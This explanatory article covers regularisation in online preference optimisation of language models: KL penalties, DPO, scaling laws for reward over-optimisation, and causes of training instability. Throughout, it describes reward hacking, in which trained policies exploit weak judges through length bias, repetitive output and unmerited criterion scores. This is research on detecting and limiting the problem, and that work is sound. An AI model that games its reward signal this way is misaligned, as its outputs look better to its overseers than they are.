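# Regularisation in Online Preference Optimisation of Language Models

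## Training a language model on repeated rounds of preference feedback

Online preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make responses like the preferred one more probable. Developers repeat this cycle, often thousands of times. They usually start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pre-training) and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning).

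The method has two characteristic failures. The first is reward over-optimisation, in which the model learns to score higher with the judge while its answers get worse, which can happen because no judge is perfect. The second is instability, in which training oscillates, collapses or slowly degrades because of how the updates behave, even when the judge is accurate. Regularisation means anything developers add to the training objective to restrain the model. The most common form is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning.

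### One round, step by step

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, illustrate a round with a user who asks which places to visit in Paris. The model being trained, called the policy and written π, gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the text before it. Because sampling is random, the same policy can answer the same question in different ways. In the illustration, one of the two responses recommends Notre-Dame and the other advises the user to skip Paris for the French countryside.

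A judge then compares the two answers. Guo and colleagues used a second, larger language model, which scored the pair in both orders so that an answer's position would not affect the result. If the judge prefers the Notre-Dame answer, the last step is to adjust the policy's parameters slightly so that this answer becomes more probable relative to the other. The updated policy then answers the next prompt. Each update in these experiments used 128 examples, and the model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or some 256,000 samples.

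A round is one cycle of sampling responses, comparing them and updating the model. It can be as short as a single update or as long as a week of data collection.

### Where the comparisons come from

People are the obvious judges, and they find it easier to choose between answers than to grade them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked for scores from 1 to 10 but gave up, partly because the scores drifted as the policy changed. But people disagree even about comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

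People are too slow and expensive to judge hundreds of thousands of samples. The classical solution is a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on a limited set of human comparisons and then use it to score as many new responses as they like. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model this way, then using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the policy so that its responses score higher.

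The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the Notre-Dame answer has a reward of 1.5 and the countryside answer 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it by giving the human-written summaries an average score of zero.

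Developers train the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the comparisons, where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The loss is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it ranks them in the wrong order.

AI judges are the third source of feedback. For the dataset *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model rated every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training on AI-labelled comparisons performed about as well as training on human-labelled ones in summarisation and two kinds of dialogue. An AI judge can also replace the reward model altogether, as in the Paris example. Guo and colleagues tried both, and the model trained online with a fixed reward model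 won under 30% of comparisons against the one trained with the large AI judge. They suggest that a reward model trained on old responses may not generalise as the policy's output shifts.

The score or verdict that training maximises is called the proxy reward, whatever its source, because it stands in for something else.

### The regularised objective

In the standard objective, training looks for the policy that maximises

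E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the penalty strength, a number that developers choose. The first term pushes probability towards responses that the judge scores highly. The second subtracts an amount that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy gives the Notre-Dame answer ten times the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.23, which reduces that answer's reward from 1.5 to 1.27. A response that is less likely under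 the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus instead, but the expected value of the log ratio over the policy's responses is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is an average over the policy's responses. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is an average over the reference model's responses, and is large when the policy gives very little probability to responses that are likely under the reference model. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, so a policy can stop producing many of the reference model's typical responses and incur only a modest penalty, but the penalty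 is large if it starts producing responses that the reference model rarely would.

At β = 0, the reference model drops out of the objective, leaving only the expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising reward alone can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities from earlier training. A very large β keeps the policy close to where it started, so it benefits little from the feedback.

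Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It limits over-optimisation by keeping the policy from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training, where the scores may mean little. It also acts as an entropy bonus, favouring a policy that spreads its probability over many responses rather than collapsing onto a single one. Neither reason concerns the stability of the updates, although people often credit the penalty with that as well.

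### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty predates its use on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to compose melodies that obeyed rules of music theory. To stop it from forgetting what it had learned from real tunes, they penalised KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network, using mathematics from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the penalty to dialogue models.

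Ziegler and colleagues then applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and gave a third reason for using it. Their labellers judged only the style of a passage, for instance how cheerful it was, so the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also showed that, without the penalty, a policy trained to maximise a sentiment classifier's score responded to a sentence from a novel with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

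In the same project, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so that the model was trained to produce the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. It wrote sexually explicit passages from innocent openings, and these were fluent because the penalty still worked, but the reward alone determined their content.

Stiennon and colleagues used the same penalty a year later on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and it became a standard part of RLHF. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still measure KL from a reference policy. Some training runs omit the penalty, including the default runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

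### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It starts from the known solution of the regularised objective and arrives at a loss that applies to preference pairs directly:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

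This loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. A response's score therefore rises as the policy makes it more likely relative to the reference model. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the logarithm is zero for both responses and the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. Minimising the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the largest updates coming from pairs whose scores are currently in the wrong order.

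The loss has no KL term, but β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. Suppose judges prefer the Notre-Dame answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the loss fits that preference when the two logarithms differ by 10 nats; with β = 0.5, a difference of 2 nats is enough. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same judgements with a smaller move. The loss is computed only from the pairs supplied, not from an average over the policy's own current responses, so the result depends a good deal on where those pairs come from.

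### Who writes the responses, and when

Offline training uses a fixed dataset of responses collected before training begins, often from other models. In iterative training, the policy at the end of one round generates the responses for the next, and developers collect a batch of comparisons before they resume updating the policy. In fully online training, the current policy generates new responses at every update. Online preference optimisation includes both iterative and fully online training, since both compare responses from the current or a recent policy.

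Large developers have tended to collect preference data in batches. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) notes that the makers of Llama 2 and Claude collected human comparisons weekly. For Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took two responses to each prompt from two different models after every round. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far but ran DPO only on the latest batches. Ziegler and colleagues tried fully online collection with human labellers and advised against it, because the software was complicated and they often discovered bad labelling only after a run had finished.

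The literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) states that no unified definition exists, and that some researchers count RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline. Stiennon and colleagues called their batched rounds of feedback "offline". Ziegler and colleagues used the word to describe how they collected human labels. In their offline runs, the policy still trained on its own fresh samples, but they did not update the reward model as the policy changed.

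In a study by Guo and colleagues, human raters preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's 64% of the time, preferred offline DPO's 8% of the time, and judged the rest to be ties. However, the offline model learned from human verdicts and the online model from those of a large AI judge, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of online training. With the smallest judge, online DPO won only 36% of comparisons against offline DPO, so part of its advantage came from the quality of the judge.

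In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison of online and offline training. Both methods used the same loss and the same human comparisons. The offline policy trained directly on the comparisons, while the online policy trained on its own samples, ranked by a preference model trained on those comparisons. On all four datasets, online training performed better at a given KL divergence from the starting model and reached higher peak performance.

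### How researchers score the result

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. Stiennon and colleagues reported that people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge. Guo and colleagues trained with one AI judge and evaluated with another because a policy may have learned the quirks of the judge used in training.

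Judges tend to prefer long answers, and models trained on their verdicts become wordy. This bias is common enough to have its own correction. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

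The remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model that wrote the answer, the difficulty of the instruction, and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the swing in win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction covers only length, so it doesn't remove other biases, such as any preference the judge has for bulleted lists.

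Studying over-optimisation requires scoring thousands of responses, and human votes are too expensive for that. Researchers instead use a model, usually a large one, to supply a gold reward, which the experiment treats as correct, and they train the policy on a different, weaker proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the gold judge has about 120 billion parameters, and the judge used in training is far smaller. Tang and colleagues plot the win rate according to a gold preference model against KL(π‖π_ref), which they treat as a budget for each method. Over-optimisation then appears as a gold score that falls while the proxy reward still rises. However, the gold model also has weaknesses, and a policy that exploits one it shares with the proxy will look like an improvement.

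## Reward over-optimisation and how it is measured

Over-optimisation begins when the gold reward, after rising with the proxy reward, starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this often happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward model. Many researchers call this reward hacking, a looser term that also covers policies that exploit a judge's mistakes without getting worse.

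Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold. They consider methods with a single setting that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. The threshold is the value of that setting past which the expected true reward falls while the other two quantities keep rising.

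### What over-optimisation is not

A model overfits when it scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score well with its training judge even on new prompts. More training prompts would help against overfitting, but they would not correct the judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the model was tested on unseen questions from a separate medical benchmark and scored by both the training judge and a stronger one. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and averaged 28% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

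If the proxy reward is wrong from the start, training produces no early gain in true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its correct answers on 84 held-out examples fell from 42 to 28. Its KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so the model had hardly changed. Stopping early helps against over-optimisation, but if the proxy conflicts with the true reward throughout training, the best policy is the reference model.

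Gold reward can also level off instead of falling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak AI judge and rescored its answers with a panel of three frontier models. The weak judge's reward rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A flat gold curve means the proxy overstates the gains, but the answers are no worse than before. The medical run did over-optimise on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450.

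Errors in a proxy are harmful only when they favour the responses that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response can't systematically lower the true reward. Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out a judge that is only too generous, since a constant bias shifts a curve up or down without changing its shape.

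### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of reward over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their policies and reward models were versions of GPT-3. Instead of human judgements, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept 10% of these for validation and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores, rescaled so that the initial policy averaged zero on both and the gold scores had a variance of one.

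Making the gold model much larger than the proxies imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n involves no training, and a larger n means harder optimisation. Its KL divergence from the initial policy has a simple formula:

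KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives zero for n = 1, about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and on this one the gold score recovered at 30,000 samples with an answer about potholes. The pattern becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

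### The two scaling laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies. They used the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the averaged curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive numbers estimated separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

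For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b d. Setting this to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the reward is back to zero. (A caption in the original paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is its location.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

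Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gold reward of b d*. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, d* = exp(a/b − 1) = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. The KL divergence at the peak is d*², about 20 nats, and the gold reward is 0.4 × 4.5, or about 1.8.

The peak is broad. In this example the gold reward is 1.68 at 9 nats and 1.70 at 36 nats, both within about 6% of the maximum. It drops to about 1.1 at 80 nats and to zero at 148. Stopping training at half or nearly twice the ideal divergence therefore loses little of the gain, though training indefinitely can lose all of it.

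Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, partly because each update starts from the previous update's policy, whereas best-of-n always samples from the initial policy. A change unrelated to the reward can increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

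### What changes the coefficients

Larger reward models over-optimise less. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size, while b fell as the reward model grew. Because b appears in an exponent, small reductions matter. If b drops from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above, the peak gold reward rises from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves from 20 nats to about 106.

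More comparisons also helped, though their effects on the coefficients were less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training with four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

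Their explanation is a mathematical model in which each response has a random, normally distributed reward and a policy has to find good ones using only the comparisons. The average gain can be no more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model no longer raises this ceiling, because the data can't tell the policy where to go. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

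For the smallest proxy, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 99.2% of the variance and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support very slow growth more strongly than they support its exact form. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not a trained policy.

Policy size mattered less in the original experiments. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL. Varying the strength of a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given KL, which bears on whether such penalties prevent over-optimisation.

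### Why noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version of it is regressional Goodhart, or selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score S is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both have an average of zero. Responses with very high proxy scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be lucky. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score s is

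E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the true reward, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. High proxy scores overestimate the true reward because of the noise, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a better response on average.

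Gao and colleagues prove this for a normally distributed true reward and an independent error that is either normal or confined to a narrow range. In the narrow-range case, the formula is approximate. Under these assumptions, noise can slow the growth of the gold reward but not reverse it. Since the measured gold reward did fall, at least one assumption must be false. The errors may have heavier tails than the proof allows or depend on what the policy writes.

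Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call extremal Goodhart. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better. A policy that follows this rule eventually writes answers longer than any in the reward model's training data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. They attribute most of b to such failures and associate a with selection on noise. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

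Khalaf and colleagues showed that a few errors in the proxy reward are enough to cause over-optimisation. They took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward everywhere except among its highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As n grew, best-of-n first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, a well-tuned method that chose less greedily did 10% better than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses rather than its overall accuracy.

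If over-optimisation comes from leaving the region that the reward model knows, retraining the reward model on fresh responses should help. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate by how much. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

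R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The last term, b d log k, is the benefit of retraining. The a term does not change, so fresh data would not reduce selection on noise. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the peak gold reward would then grow in proportion to k without limit. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation diminished from one iteration to the next, but improvements began to level off after three iterations.

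### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which differ from DPO only in the loss function. IPO uses a squared error to aim for a fixed margin between the winner and the loser, while SLiC's loss is zero once the margin is large enough. The gold measure was the win rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

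For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many of the runs with weak constraints performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b log d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that the logarithm is needed.

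The DPO loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset, because it compares the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), only for responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses to a prompt. One label prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third response has no label. If the reference model finds the first two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give them 50% each, or 1% each and the unlabelled response 98%. The original regularised objective would penalise the second policy heavily if the reference model rarely gave the third response, but the DPO loss does not.

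In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data. Real datasets leave far more room for this because they cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. The policy's implicit reward is unreliable for responses that the comparisons don't cover, so it causes the same problem as a faulty reward model. Standard training checks may miss this problem, since for DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs had little or no relation to the win rate.

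Judges tend to favour long answers, so length may contribute to over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each KL divergence but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one, although its length-adjusted win rates were higher. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in those kept close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest features first.

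### Measurements on newer models

These experiments used a fixed set of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) looked for the same pattern in online DPO, using Qwen3 models that wrote stories. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters using Reddit votes on human-written stories, then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Each policy then trained on pairs of its own stories, ranked by one of the smaller judges.

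Raychev and colleagues rated successive versions of each policy on the Elo scale used in chess. In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the standard scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of the gold judge's comparisons between the two. At the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had a rating of 542.

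A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how well it would train a policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but judges that answered directly produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Within one judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later one with 82.3%. However, the gold judge also answered directly, so it may have shared some of the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to be conclusive.

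With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affects where the peak occurs, but they measured KL distance rather than training steps. Both results could hold if a larger policy covers the same KL distance in fewer steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation more directly. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three members of the stronger panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The increase was about the same for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

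Whether a policy counts as over-optimised can still depend on which measure is treated as gold. In the runs by Raychev and colleagues, one policy was highly rated even though 94% of its stories began with the same line. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the stronger judge, frontier models preferred its answers only when marking them against the list of criteria. When judging overall quality without the list, they preferred the original model's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

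## How training becomes unstable over many rounds

Unlike over-optimisation, instability comes from how the updates behave, so it can ruin a run even when the reward is accurate. A falling win rate can result from either failure alone or from both together.

### A collapse with an accurate judge, and a smooth run with a biased one

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used online DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems. A program checked each final answer against the known solution. They left out multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, so the model had few ways to exploit the reward. Some runs still collapsed. Answers became very short, and accuracy on held-out problems fell as the answers shortened. The risk was greater when the reference model stayed fixed and when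 training was faster. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the collapse was partly due to the distribution of answer lengths, which had one peak at very short answers and another at very long ones.

They also trained the model on ordinary chatbot requests, scored by an off-the-shelf reward model that favours long answers. The answers grew steadily longer as the policy exploited that bias, with no collapse. The policy's length-controlled win rate, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A more accurate reward model might have fixed this run, but better scoring would not have fixed the maths runs, where the scores were already accurate.

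### Which measurements tell them apart

The simplest way to distinguish over-optimisation from unstable updates is to score the policy's answers again with a stronger judge. If the training reward is still rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the policy is over-optimised. If the training reward has fallen too, unstable updates are the more likely cause, because a policy that exploits the training judge still scores well with it. However, an unstable run can look healthy on this test until shortly before it fails.

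Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed such runs closely. Their models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to answer questions using a search engine and earned a reward when the answer exactly matched the reference answer. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one the score

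A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive score and lowers the probability of those with a negative score. This is reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, not preference optimisation in the strict sense, but it also learns by comparing the policy's own answers.

All four models that Deng and colleagues tested collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they describe in most detail, the probability of correct answers at first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120 this probability declined slowly, while the reward kept rising and the size of the gradients stayed stable. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell. The decline in probability was therefore detectable about 60 steps before the gradients showed a problem.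 Answer length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so neither would have helped to detect the collapse, even though length was the obvious symptom in the maths runs. *RPO* (2026) also describes GRPO runs in which answers suddenly shortened, around iteration 200.

Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is harder to interpret, and a sudden change in it is more informative than its level. Entropy rose slowly and then sharply before the search runs collapsed. In the maths experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, it fell substantially in every regime except offline training, including in runs that ended with good results.

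### Fresh pairs can lose their contrast

In online preference optimisation, the policy generates the responses it is trained on, so each update changes the next batch of data. In ordinary supervised training, the data stay the same. This feedback can make the two responses in a pair too similar to provide a useful training signal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in self-rewarding training, where a model judges its own answers and then runs DPO on the best and the worst. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also converged. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

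−β (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where m is the difference between the two implicit rewards and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the two representations. As the answers converge, the gradient therefore goes to zero. When they took rejected answers from the initial model and some chosen answers from a further-trained one, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.7% to 29.4% for a similar amount of computation.

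A vanishing gradient can make training erratic as well as stall it. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When all the gradients are tiny, this division scales them up, even if they are mostly noise. A small constant in the denominator, epsilon, limits this effect. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and found that a larger epsilon made this less common. They also attribute the divergence to Adam scaling up tiny gradients, though they did not test this explanation separately.

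### Errors carry over into the next round

In iterative DPO, each round usually starts from the policy the previous round produced, and often uses it as the new reference model too. The new round therefore starts with whatever that policy learned from wrong labels.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested this by corrupting the labels. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three rounds of DPO. In the later rounds, the model wrote new answers, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in a random fraction of the pairs. The table gives the win rates against the supervised model, in per cent.

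| Pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The model improved in every round with clean labels, but peaked in round two when 10% of the labels were wrong. The policy is trained on only one label per pair, so it can memorise the wrong ones. Fu and Xue argue that these errors then pass into the next policy and the next reference model, and grow. Random errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so they would do less harm if each pair were labelled many times. The DPO loss would then be lowest where the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by log 9, or about 2.2, which is a smaller lead than clean labels would produce but in the right direction.

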